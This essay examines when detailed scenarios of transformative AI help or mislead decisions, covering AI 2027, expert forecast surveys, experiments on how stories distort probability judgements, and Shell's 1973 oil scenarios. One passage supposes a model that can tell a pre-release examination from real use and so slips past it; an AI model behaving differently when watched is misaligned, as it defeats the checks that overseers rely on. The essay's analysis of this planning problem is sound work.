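# When detailed scenarios of transformative AI help decisions and when they mislead

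## What scenarios are for, and why AI makes the choice of method hard

Scenario planning means describing how the future might unfold in order to make better decisions now. It descends from military war games. During the Cold War, analysts began applying the same techniques to international crises in which politics mattered as much as armies. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought them into business in the 1970s, and climate scientists later adopted them too. In the past few years, AI researchers have written their own scenarios, some with dates and numbers for unprecedented events.

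Scenarios are attractive when there are no past cases to learn from. An insurer can price fire cover from records of past fires, but a government preparing for machines that can do most human work has no such records. It still has to decide what to do, even if it decides to wait.

### Terms

Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. Systems that took over most office work and most scientific research would very probably qualify, but a much better translation program would not.

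A scenario is a connected account of how the future could unfold, with or without a probability attached. In one AI example, companies automate their own research, governments notice late and a few firms end up with most of the power. Parson (2008), in *Useful global-change scenarios*, used a stricter definition, which requires that the description also serve to inform a decision. A good deal of writing about the future of AI would not meet this definition, because it doesn't address any particular decision.

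A detailed scenario gives a specific sequence of events, often with dates, actors and quantities. The best-known AI example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 to two alternative endings. A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios that planners intend to use together. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of this kind as the usual product of scenario planning. For AI, a set might pair a future in which progress stalls with one in which AI systems speed up their own development.

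A forecast gives the probability of a defined event, or the expected value and range of a quantity. An example is "There is a 30% chance that an AI system will run a software company without human staff before 2030."

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) states that people strongly disagree about whether the length of the tasks AI can complete will grow at an ever faster rate, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions.

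People have long disagreed about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. Parson objected that makers of climate scenarios often called every scenario in a set "plausible" while declining to say whether the middle ones were likelier than the extremes. Parson accepted the case for omitting probabilities when a scenario is a rich, qualitative story that its users help write. But readers of public scenarios had no part in writing them, so they need to know how likely the makers think each future is. Readers of a published AI story need a probability for the same reason, even though the story is too intricate for a single probability to be meaningful.

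### Five uses

People write scenarios for at least five purposes, and they often do not say which one they have in mind.

The most obvious use of a scenario is prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues named predictive accuracy as their goal, and people can test such a scenario by waiting to see whether it comes true. Readers still need to know what kind of guess its dates represent. The team considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental work, but their median dates were later. Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

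Writing a story out step by step can also expose hidden assumptions, which is useful even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Eli Lifland, another co-author, gave an example in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research. The team wanted a hopeful ending that would still work if a pause of two or three months was too short to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They tried for a while and could not write one that seemed realistic, so the hopeful ending they published assumes that a few months would be enough.

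To test a plan, a planner can start with the plan and look for futures in which it would fail. Suppose an AI company intends to catch dangerous behaviour by examining each model before release. It might ask how well that procedure would work if a model could tell an examination from real use. The exercise is just as useful if such a future is unlikely.

Using a scenario for rehearsal requires people to act it out. In a tabletop exercise, participants play ministers or company executives and respond to events as an organiser reveals them, so that in a real crisis they have already faced some of the choices. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 such exercises, though they used them as material for their story.

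Another purpose of scenarios is persuasion. Lifland said that the team hoped to reach a wide audience, and that a danger feels more pressing and real in a story than in an abstract argument.

Success at one of these purposes doesn't show that a scenario succeeds at the others, because each has a different test. Hulme and Dessai (2008), in *Predicting, deciding, learning*, made this point by asking separately whether the climate scenarios that the United Kingdom published between 1991 and 2002 had envisaged the future correctly, whether they had led to good decisions and whether anyone had learned from them. A prediction can come true without any official having acted on it, and building a scenario can teach the people who do it a great deal even if the finished document is useless to everyone else.

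The goals of prediction and persuasion conflict most directly over detail. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Lifland conceded the trade-off and recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems in *AI 2027* acquire. Choosing the most likely event at every step does not help either, because it produces an improbably calm future. If some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, as in Lifland's illustration, the most likely story for each month is that it does not happen, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three.

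A set of scenarios written for NASA failed to shape the decision it was meant to inform, but it seems to have brought an assumption into the open. In 2005 a new director of the Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three futures. In one of them the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with commercial and international partners. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the outward-looking futures, many of them believing that commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote more familiar ones. Yet according to a study by González and Heracleous, which Chermack and colleagues summarise, the integrator idea spread during and after the retreat and led to partnerships with industry and a new post of chief technologist. The evidence is one study by an insider who had spent more than thirty years in the organisation.

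### How far apart the forecasts are

Experts disagree widely about when transformative AI will come. If they agreed, a planner could use their forecast and would have less need for scenarios.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also surveys superforecasters, people whose predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments were unusually accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts in the first three rounds spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. In the April and May 2026 round, published that June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panelists forecast when AGI would arrive.

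The milestone was a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. And running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The question resolves when more than half the panelists agree that such a system exists. (A footnote to the same publication words the standard differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so even this careful definition is a little blurred.)

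The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047. Because the dates assume arrival before 2100, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%) and 20% by 2039 (80% of 25%), though medians of separate questions do not multiply exactly.

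Five months later, several of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published their own dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have its automated researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The panel's date of 2050 is more than twenty years later.

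The two groups are forecasting different milestones, which may explain some of the gap between their dates. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower achievement than the panel's milestone, since it has to excel only at AI research. But *AI 2027* also gives an earlier date for a system that beats top experts at virtually everything, which is a harder target than the panel's 90th-percentile professional. The panel's question also requires the system to be on sale, affordable and acknowledged by half the panel, which could add some years but is unlikely to add twenty.

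New evidence explains a little more. The *AI 2027* team was influenced most by an autumn report from METR, which measures AI capabilities. The report estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The panelists had already answered in the spring. Still, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 as early as August.

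Recent experience counts against the slower dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, though AI experts had too. One of the panel's answers fits this pattern. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. The other group's dates have been unsteady too. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*.

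Both groups consider transformative AI within fifteen years a real possibility. The panel's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will be comparable in importance to agriculture or the rise of humans.

Splitting the difference between 2027 and 2050 does not help a planner much. A programme built for the midpoint, around 2038, would arrive more than a decade late if the earlier date is right and more than a decade early if the later one is.

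### What kind of decision it is

The choice of method depends at least as much on the decision as on the date, and four features of a decision matter most.

The choice of method depends partly on whether mistakes can be undone. A company can withdraw a chatbot feature, but it cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once other people have downloaded them. A single best guess is often enough when mistakes are easy to undo, but when they are permanent, unlikely futures deserve attention too. Delay can also be risky. Smit and Moraitis, in another study that Chermack and colleagues summarise, describe the tension between staying flexible and moving early to pre-empt a rival, using a staged airport expansion and a mining company's acquisitions as cases. While a government waits to regulate AI, companies may make the choice for it.

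Lead time is the time between deciding on an action and the action taking effect. Drafting a reporting rule might take months, whereas training a corps of inspectors or negotiating a treaty is likely to take years. AI can advance faster than that. In August 2026, even the most aggressive forecast from the *AI 2027* team's model gave less than a 4% chance to the degree of AI-driven acceleration that the team inferred from METR's report in November. A measure that takes two years to set up therefore has to be started before such news arrives.

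The choice of method also depends on whether the options are already known. A ministry with three draft bills can compare them across many futures. If nobody has yet thought of the right response, comparing the existing ones will not produce it, and a story or exercise that pushes people to invent something may be more useful. The integrator role at the Johnson Space Center was an option of that sort.

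Finally, decision-makers may not be able to see trouble coming. An official can follow METR's public measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and still not know at what length to act. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it is unclear what length would correspond to an AI that could replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite length would.

Greater intelligence will not remove these difficulties. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) argued that there are more possible combinations of choices, evidence and explanatory models than a person or a machine can work through, and that deep uncertainty limits accuracy in any case. Pilditch recommended using methods that researchers have developed for this situation, two of which are prominent.

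In robust decision making, analysts test policies against many simulated futures to find the conditions under which each policy fails. They then revise the policies, looking for one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

An adaptive pathway is a sequence of planned actions, with the conditions for switching from one to the next fixed in advance. This lets a government start with modest measures and keep stronger ones ready.

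AI makes both robust decision making and adaptive pathways harder to use. Robust decision making needs a model to compute the futures, and people disagree about the model itself. Adaptive pathways need warning signs that appear early enough for the next action to take effect.

### Judging a case

Judging whether a scenario helped requires knowing which decision it was meant to serve, and often it was not meant to serve any. Parson found that climate scenarios had only weak and indirect links to practical decisions, largely because their makers wrote them for official assessments with no particular decision-maker in mind.

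The next question is what changed because of the scenario. In a third study summarised by Chermack and colleagues, Wade and colleagues read the public reports of 24 large Australian companies that had used climate scenarios. Many treated the work as a formality, and only some could point to a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management.

Where something did change, we also need to ask what would have happened otherwise. The fair comparison may be with no scenario, a plain forecast or another method. The Johnson Space Center might have sought commercial partners anyway as private spaceflight grew, and we cannot rule that out from the history of one organisation.

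The last question is how a scenario went wrong. A scenario can mislead because events take another course, or because its readers mistake one possible future for the expected one. Even a sound scenario can do harm when people other than its creators use it. Parson observed that scenarios tend to be the most vivid and most widely reported part of an assessment, and that other people put them to uses their creators did not foresee, often without the original assumptions and qualifications.

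## What experiments and reviews show about the effect of scenarios on judgement

Researchers have tried to measure how scenarios affect people's judgement. Some asked people for probabilities or recommendations before and after they worked with a scenario, and others gave different groups different versions of a question. Researchers can check some of the answers against probability theory.

### The arithmetic of a long story

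The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. The second factor cannot exceed 1, so both things happening can never be more probable than the first happening. Adding a detail to a story therefore either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

A story with ten details has an 11% chance of happening if each detail has an 80% chance once all the earlier ones have happened, which is how people usually think their way through a story. This is true even if the details are not independent. But if 80% is the chance of each detail taken by itself, the chance of the whole story depends on how the details are connected. It could be almost 80% if they tend to occur together, or close to zero if they make each other less likely. A critic who multiplies stand-alone probabilities for events that tend to occur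 together will therefore underestimate the story's chance.

An outcome can also be likely even when each story that leads to it is unlikely. Suppose twelve stories lead to the same outcome, each has a 5% chance, and no two can both come true. The outcome then has a 60% chance.

### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often judge a scenario more probable when it includes more detail, although adding detail cannot raise its probability. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion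 of Poland.

The invasion and the suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the suspension alone. They also thought a 30% fall in American oil consumption less likely (0.22%) than the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%). In a parallel test with 245 students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

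Some of this may not be a reasoning error. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of Poland, while the others learned of a way relations could break down. If so, the first group's estimates were too low because they had overlooked a possible cause. Tversky and Kahneman themselves described the earthquake as a reminder of how a flood could happen. They also suggested that the gap was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning the prices adds less.

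A reminder cannot explain the mistakes people make when they see both versions at once. In the best-known of these tests, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Doctors made the same kind of error when they ranked the possible symptoms of, for instance, a patient with a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% ranked a rare symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the rare symptom on its own. The researchers asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken the rare symptom on its own to mean that the patient had no others, and 60 said they had not.

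A causal link makes the error more common. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and to have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the question was about two different men, one who had had a heart attack and one who was over 55. Scenarios consist largely of causal links, so readers are likely to make the same error with them. Statistical training helps, but in one group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still got the Linda question wrong.

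A detailed AI scenario can reasonably raise a reader's probability for its ending if it describes a route to that ending which the reader had overlooked. But it is an error to judge the ending more likely to happen by that route than to happen at all. An organiser can check for this error by asking readers for both probabilities.

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. False details were one reason. Another was that people who estimate by telling stories favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. If a plan can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, it will fail about 40% of the time, even though no single story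 of its failure sounds convincing.

### Imagining many futures at once

Imagining several scenarios might keep a single one from misleading people. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this with some of the political experts whose forecasts he had followed for almost twenty years, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment*.

*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes how Tetlock asked experts, around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, whether Canada would break up. Their first probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then divided those outcomes into many sub-scenarios, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. The probabilities the experts gave these sub-scenarios added up to 1.58 on average.

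The experts Tetlock called foxes did worst, though they had forecast better than hedgehogs in the rest of the study. Foxes draw on many partial ideas, while hedgehogs apply one big theory to everything. The foxes' probabilities now added up to 2.09. According to Econlib (2006), foxes who specialised in the subject were the most prone to the error. The article also mentions a similar exercise on Japan's economy.

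Scaling the numbers back so that they add up to 100% doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an expert gives a country's break-up a 10% chance, then considers eight ways in which it could break up and two in which it could hold together. If the expert overestimates each of the ten by five percentage points, the chance of break-up rises to 50% and that of survival to 100%. Scaling these figures back to a total of 100% still leaves break-up at 33%, because the expert imagined more versions of break-up than of survival. When Tetlock's foxes adjusted their numbers this way, their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

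The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1, so a total of 1.58 is an error whatever happens to Canada. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, because it depends partly on how history turned out. Canada stayed together, so anyone who had raised the odds of a break-up got a worse score. Two topics are also too few to show what would happen in more turbulent cases, which may include AI. Todd found that superforecasters and AI experts had both underestimated 18 months of AI progress. An exercise that made dramatic outcomes seem likelier might have improved their forecasts, but only because its bias would have offset their underestimates.

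### Confidence and recommendations

Scenario consultants often say that their method reduces overconfidence. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes two early experiments with conflicting results. Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, on strategic issues they had chosen themselves. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges around their forecasts, which suggests they became less sure. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago five decades ahead. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

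Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about their subjects, so either difference could explain the conflicting results. A scenario may also have opposite effects on different people. It may show a manager with a fixed view of next year's market share that the view could be wrong, while giving a student who has never thought about Chicago in 2045 a first story about it.

Phadnis and colleagues tested working experts on real decisions. They ran three workshops at US transport agencies that were choosing which infrastructure to invest in over the next 30 years. The participants included freight company executives, government planners and academics. A few days beforehand, each expert filled in a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of several scenarios, keeping a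 similar mix of backgrounds in each group.

In the morning, each group watched a video about its own scenario, discussed what the region would need in that future, and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful. The experts then filled in the questionnaire again. After lunch, the groups met to watch the videos for all the scenarios and compare their votes, and the experts filled in the questionnaire a third time.

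At a state transport department, the researchers could compare 343 pairs of answers from before and after the workshop. The expert had changed either the recommendation or the stated confidence in 55% of them. At an ocean port, 70% of 285 pairs changed. Yet overall confidence barely changed. The average went from 0.811 to 0.814 at the port, and the number of "highly certain" answers went from 158 to 157 at the state department. Votes in favour of the investments fell from 274 to 249 at the state department.

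The morning session, in which each expert worked with only one scenario, moved opinions towards that scenario. When port experts changed their judgements of investments their group had found useful, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments the group had found wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who started with the highest level of confidence changed only about 36% of their judgements.

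The third workshop, at a federal agency, measured support for flexible strategies. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, which ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money without yet choosing projects. After the experts had worked with several scenarios, the share of answers that favoured specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%.

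None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone present. Some people answer slightly differently when asked the same question twice, and a day's discussion with other specialists could change minds without any scenario, so we can't attribute all of the 55% and 70% to the scenarios. The drift towards the assigned scenario is harder to attribute to chance, but this evidence is partly circular because the same experts filled in the questionnaire and cast the votes that defined "useful" and "wasteful". The study also did not test whether the new recommendations were better than the old ones.

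The morning result matters most for AI, because many people who read a detailed AI scenario read only one, as the transport experts had by lunch.

### Scenario training and probability training

A forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, allowed a better-controlled comparison. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Good Judgment Project team randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. In the first year, the groups the team compared included about 1,600 people.

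Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, take more possibilities seriously and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 1, an error that Tetlock, one of the researchers, had found. Probability training taught people to start from a reference class (a group of similar past cases), average estimates from several sources and watch for overconfidence.

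The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. The table shows average first-year scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, middle weeks | Alone, last week | Team, first week | Team, middle weeks | Team, last week |
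|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training was better overall than no training but worse than probability training. It helped most in the first week of a question, when forecasters have the least information. By the middle weeks its advantage had disappeared for both groups in the table. Mellers and colleagues dropped it in the second year and kept probability training. A follow-up paper, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), found that a training course of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group.

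This is the best evidence that thinking in scenarios can make forecasts more accurate, provided that people are also taught about common mistakes. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average and included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Forecasters could compare Berlusconi with many past prime ministers, but people don't agree on a reference class for transformative AI, so probability training may lose some of its advantage there. No one has tested this, and a test would take decades.

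### Scenarios and forecasts as aids to a decision

Planners may care less about accuracy than about choosing a good policy. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts as aids to making that choice. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, balancing economic and environmental goals under great uncertainty. Some saw a display built around scenarios and others saw one built around forecasts.

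Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, gave more detail in a talk covered in *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023). The researchers randomly assigned people to the two displays. They had identified 18 strategies with relatively high expected value, meaning a good average result when each future is weighted by its probability. Five of these were also robust across many futures.

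The two groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally good at finding strategies with high expected value. But people with the scenario display chose the robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. People with the forecast display were more likely to say they had pictured a single future and planned for it, even though only their display gave probabilities.

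So paying attention to unlikely futures can improve a choice of policy, even though it distorts probability estimates. But these participants gave up little by playing safe, because all five robust strategies were among the 18 with high expected value. If protection against the worst case costs billions or delays a useful technology for years, people who concentrate on that case may sacrifice too much to avoid it. Several of the researchers also worked at RAND, a research organisation that promotes robust strategies, and so had a professional interest in the result.

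The experiment gave less support to the idea that scenarios help people design additional and more adaptive options, which was the starting point of *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the project description from the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions. The two groups made different choices but explored in almost the same way. A ministry that already has several draft AI policies might therefore gain more from scenarios than one that doesn't know what to do, although an exercise designed to prompt new ideas could give a different result.

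Group discussion may get in the way of new ideas. Parker pointed out that people who brainstorm together tend to produce fewer ideas than the same people working separately, because nobody can think of a new idea while discussing someone else's. To guard against this, participants can write down their own ideas before discussing the combined list. Parker also stressed that little of this research has been done on scenarios themselves. Such experiments are difficult because senior decision-makers are few, their time is expensive and their real tasks are hard to reproduce.

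### Reviews of use in organisations

For the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), researchers from RAND and RAND Europe gathered 52 studies that evaluated or classified scenario methods, and found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that people often claim. Advocates of scenarios usually point to less systematic evidence from a few famous company stories, above all Shell's reputation for having been ready for the oil shock of 1973.

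Only one of the 52 studies measured whether scenarios improved an organisation's performance. It found that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues pointed out, though, that successful firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning. The European Environment Agency found no study that checked years later whether scenarios had led organisations to more robust strategies.

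The review found specific weaknesses. Managers may reject a scenario that describes a threat they have no workable response to. Scenario writers also struggle to include surprises. In 1999, a US commission examined 20 scenario studies of national security and found that they mostly extended current worries. A separate comparison covered 22 scenario studies, and none of those based on a formal model included a surprise. AI scenarios that get their dates from a model of past trends may have the same weakness.

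Several studies suggested that people learn more from creating scenarios than from reading finished ones. If so, a widely read AI scenario may teach the few people who wrote it more than it teaches its readers.

Thomas Scherer reviewed more than 100 books and articles on prediction for *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, published by fp21, a group that works on how foreign policy is made. Scherer found strong evidence for trained human forecasting and for statistical models, but little beyond anecdote for foresight, a broader field that includes scenario workshops. Some of the foresight research was circular. For example, one survey of 66 large firms concluded that firms which practised foresight were more likely to use it in their strategy. Many of the case studies came from advocates, and some of the researchers also worked as foresight consultants.

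The most interesting positive result comes from a study that compared the foresight practices of 70 firms in 2008 with their profitability in 2015. Firms whose practices matched their needs had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 10% for firms that did one level more or one level less than they needed. If companies did foresight work only because they could afford it, we might expect the firms that did the most to be highly profitable too. But the study did not randomly assign practices to firms, and well-run companies may be good both at judging how much foresight they need and at making money.

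Researchers who have looked for lasting effects of scenarios on government have found few. Twenty years after a 1997 scenario project in New Zealand's health sector, participants said that people had discussed the scenarios briefly and then quickly forgotten them. Researchers who studied foresight exercises by Dutch provinces and municipalities struggled to find any connection between the exercises and later policies. A year after a workshop in Mali on the future of local farming, 92% of participants said it had helped them to build relationships, but the researchers saw no obvious change in policy.

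The US Coast Guard may be an exception. It has run scenario exercises since 1998, and more than 1,000 staff have taken part. A 2021 review concluded that some planning from the first round had helped it adapt quickly after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Unlike the New Zealand project, the Coast Guard's exercises became a regular part of its planning, which could be why they lasted. The evidence for their benefits comes mostly from participants' own reports.

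Almost nobody has run a test that could have detected an improvement in organisations' performance from using scenarios, so the lack of a proven benefit tells us little. fp21 describes the situation as a yellow light, not a red one. The New Zealand and Dutch cases are stronger evidence against a benefit, because researchers looked for an effect on policy and found little or none. But officials in those cases seem to have made little use of the scenarios, so the cases can't show what would have happened if officials had acted on them. For probability estimates the evidence is negative, since Tetlock's experts became less accurate when they used scenarios, at least if they had no training in how to avoid the usual mistakes.

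Accurate forecasts often go unused too. A follow-up to the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament found virtually no evidence that even the best forecasts had reached intelligence reports, let alone policy. A government that replaced scenarios with forecasts would still have to get someone to act on the forecasts.

The importance of the missing evidence depends partly on how much time and money a scenario project takes, but Scherer found almost no discussion of costs for any of the methods. The Canadian government's foresight centre estimates that a study of a complex issue takes two to twelve months, so a ministry with a year to prepare for a new generation of AI systems could spend the whole year on scenarios.

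## Shell: the oil shock of 1973 and the record since

In October 1973 war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab oil producers imposed an embargo on countries that supported Israel, and the price of oil quadrupled. Shell's planners had described a similar crisis to the company's top managers a year earlier. In its own history of the method, Shell claims its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". It is much harder to find out what they did differently as a result.

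### What the planners wrote before the embargo

The main account comes from Pierre Wack, an economist who led Shell's scenario planners from 1971 to 1981. Wack (1985) writes in *Scenarios* that Shell had been planning with a computerised system that looked six years ahead and assumed continued growth. Long-range studies in the late 1960s cast doubt on that assumption. They suggested that the world would soon have almost no spare capacity to produce oil, that any extra supply would have to come from the Persian Gulf, and that the Gulf states would have good reasons to hold it back.

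Shell produced its first full set of scenarios in 1971. One repeated the company's existing forecast, and the others varied the obvious unknowns, such as economic growth and the tax that producing countries would charge. Wack wrote that Shell's top managers could find nothing in them to act on. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on an exploration project, but they could use geology to judge those risks. The scenarios listed uncertainties without offering any way to judge them.

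Wack's team then tried to separate what was already settled from what was still open. Wack called the settled part "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, a flood will reach the foothills of the Himalayas within two days and Benares about a week later. An equivalent for AI might be the data centres now under construction, which will add computing power when they open.

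To find the predetermined elements in the oil market, the planners examined each exporting country's incentives, based on how much oil it had and how much money it could usefully spend. They concluded that no exporter had both plenty of oil and enough uses for the revenue. Saudi Arabia could have pumped 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but it would have earned more than it could spend, and inflation would have reduced the value of the surplus. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would run down, so it would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. Meanwhile, the imports of the United States, Western Europe and Japan were growing faster and faster.

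By 1973 the team was sure that oil prices would rise steeply during the decade and that producers would restrict output for political reasons. They did not know when this would happen, how high prices would go or how governments and companies would react.

In September 1972, Wack's team presented a set of six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply is disrupted around 1975, when an important price agreement was due for renegotiation. Its three versions differed in whether private companies dealt with the shortage, governments intervened, or nobody solved it and an energy crisis followed.

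The planners wrote the B scenarios for managers who did not believe the A scenarios. Most people at Shell took it for granted that their job was to find more oil, build more refineries and order more tankers. The B scenarios started from these managers' assumption that there would be enough oil, then spelled out what else would have to be true. One version required ten years of low economic growth, just as a boom was starting. Another required three "miracles". First, explorers would have to make huge finds in every oil region at once, though Shell's own experts put the chance at 30% in each region. Second, producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted. Third, there could be no wars, accidents or unusual peaks in demand, because there would be no spare oil to cover them.

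Detail usually makes a story more convincing and less probable, but here the planners used it to make a comfortable belief less convincing. If there were five oil regions and the finds were independent, the first miracle alone would have had about a one in 400 chance. Wack thought the B family was the main reason top management paid attention.

Even so, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios in the following months. Wack concluded that a good document was not enough and that planners had to change how managers saw the world. According to *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), Wack and a colleague, Ted Newland, used a retreat at a French monastery to plan how to frustrate senior executives for four or five days, hoping the rising tension would make the executives more receptive.

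For 1973 the team dropped the B family and made the disruption its standard expectation, comparing Shell to a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. It also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, which it considered illusions. In these the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, roughly the times needed to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay it off. Managers could use them to measure their regret, meaning how much worse off Shell would be if it had prepared for a crisis that did not come, compared with planning for what actually happened.

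### From the scenarios to decisions

Wack described in detail how managers came to think differently, but wrote little about what they then did. He named a few organisational decisions: to use scenarios more widely, to have operating companies check their strategies against them, to warn governments and to give national subsidiaries more independence. He also conceded that the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the crisis, which would have forced any oil company to think again.

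The scenarios were also a poor guide to the size of the shock. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reviewed the scenario books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). A study from January 1971 had apparently not considered a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. In the January 1973 book, nine months before the embargo, the highest price in any scenario was $6.15. The journalist Art Kleiner wrote in *The man who saw the future* (strategy+business, 2003) that the planners had warned of prices as high as $10, and that oil reached $13 by 1975. The $6.15 figure is better supported, at least for January 1973, because Jefferson quotes the book itself.

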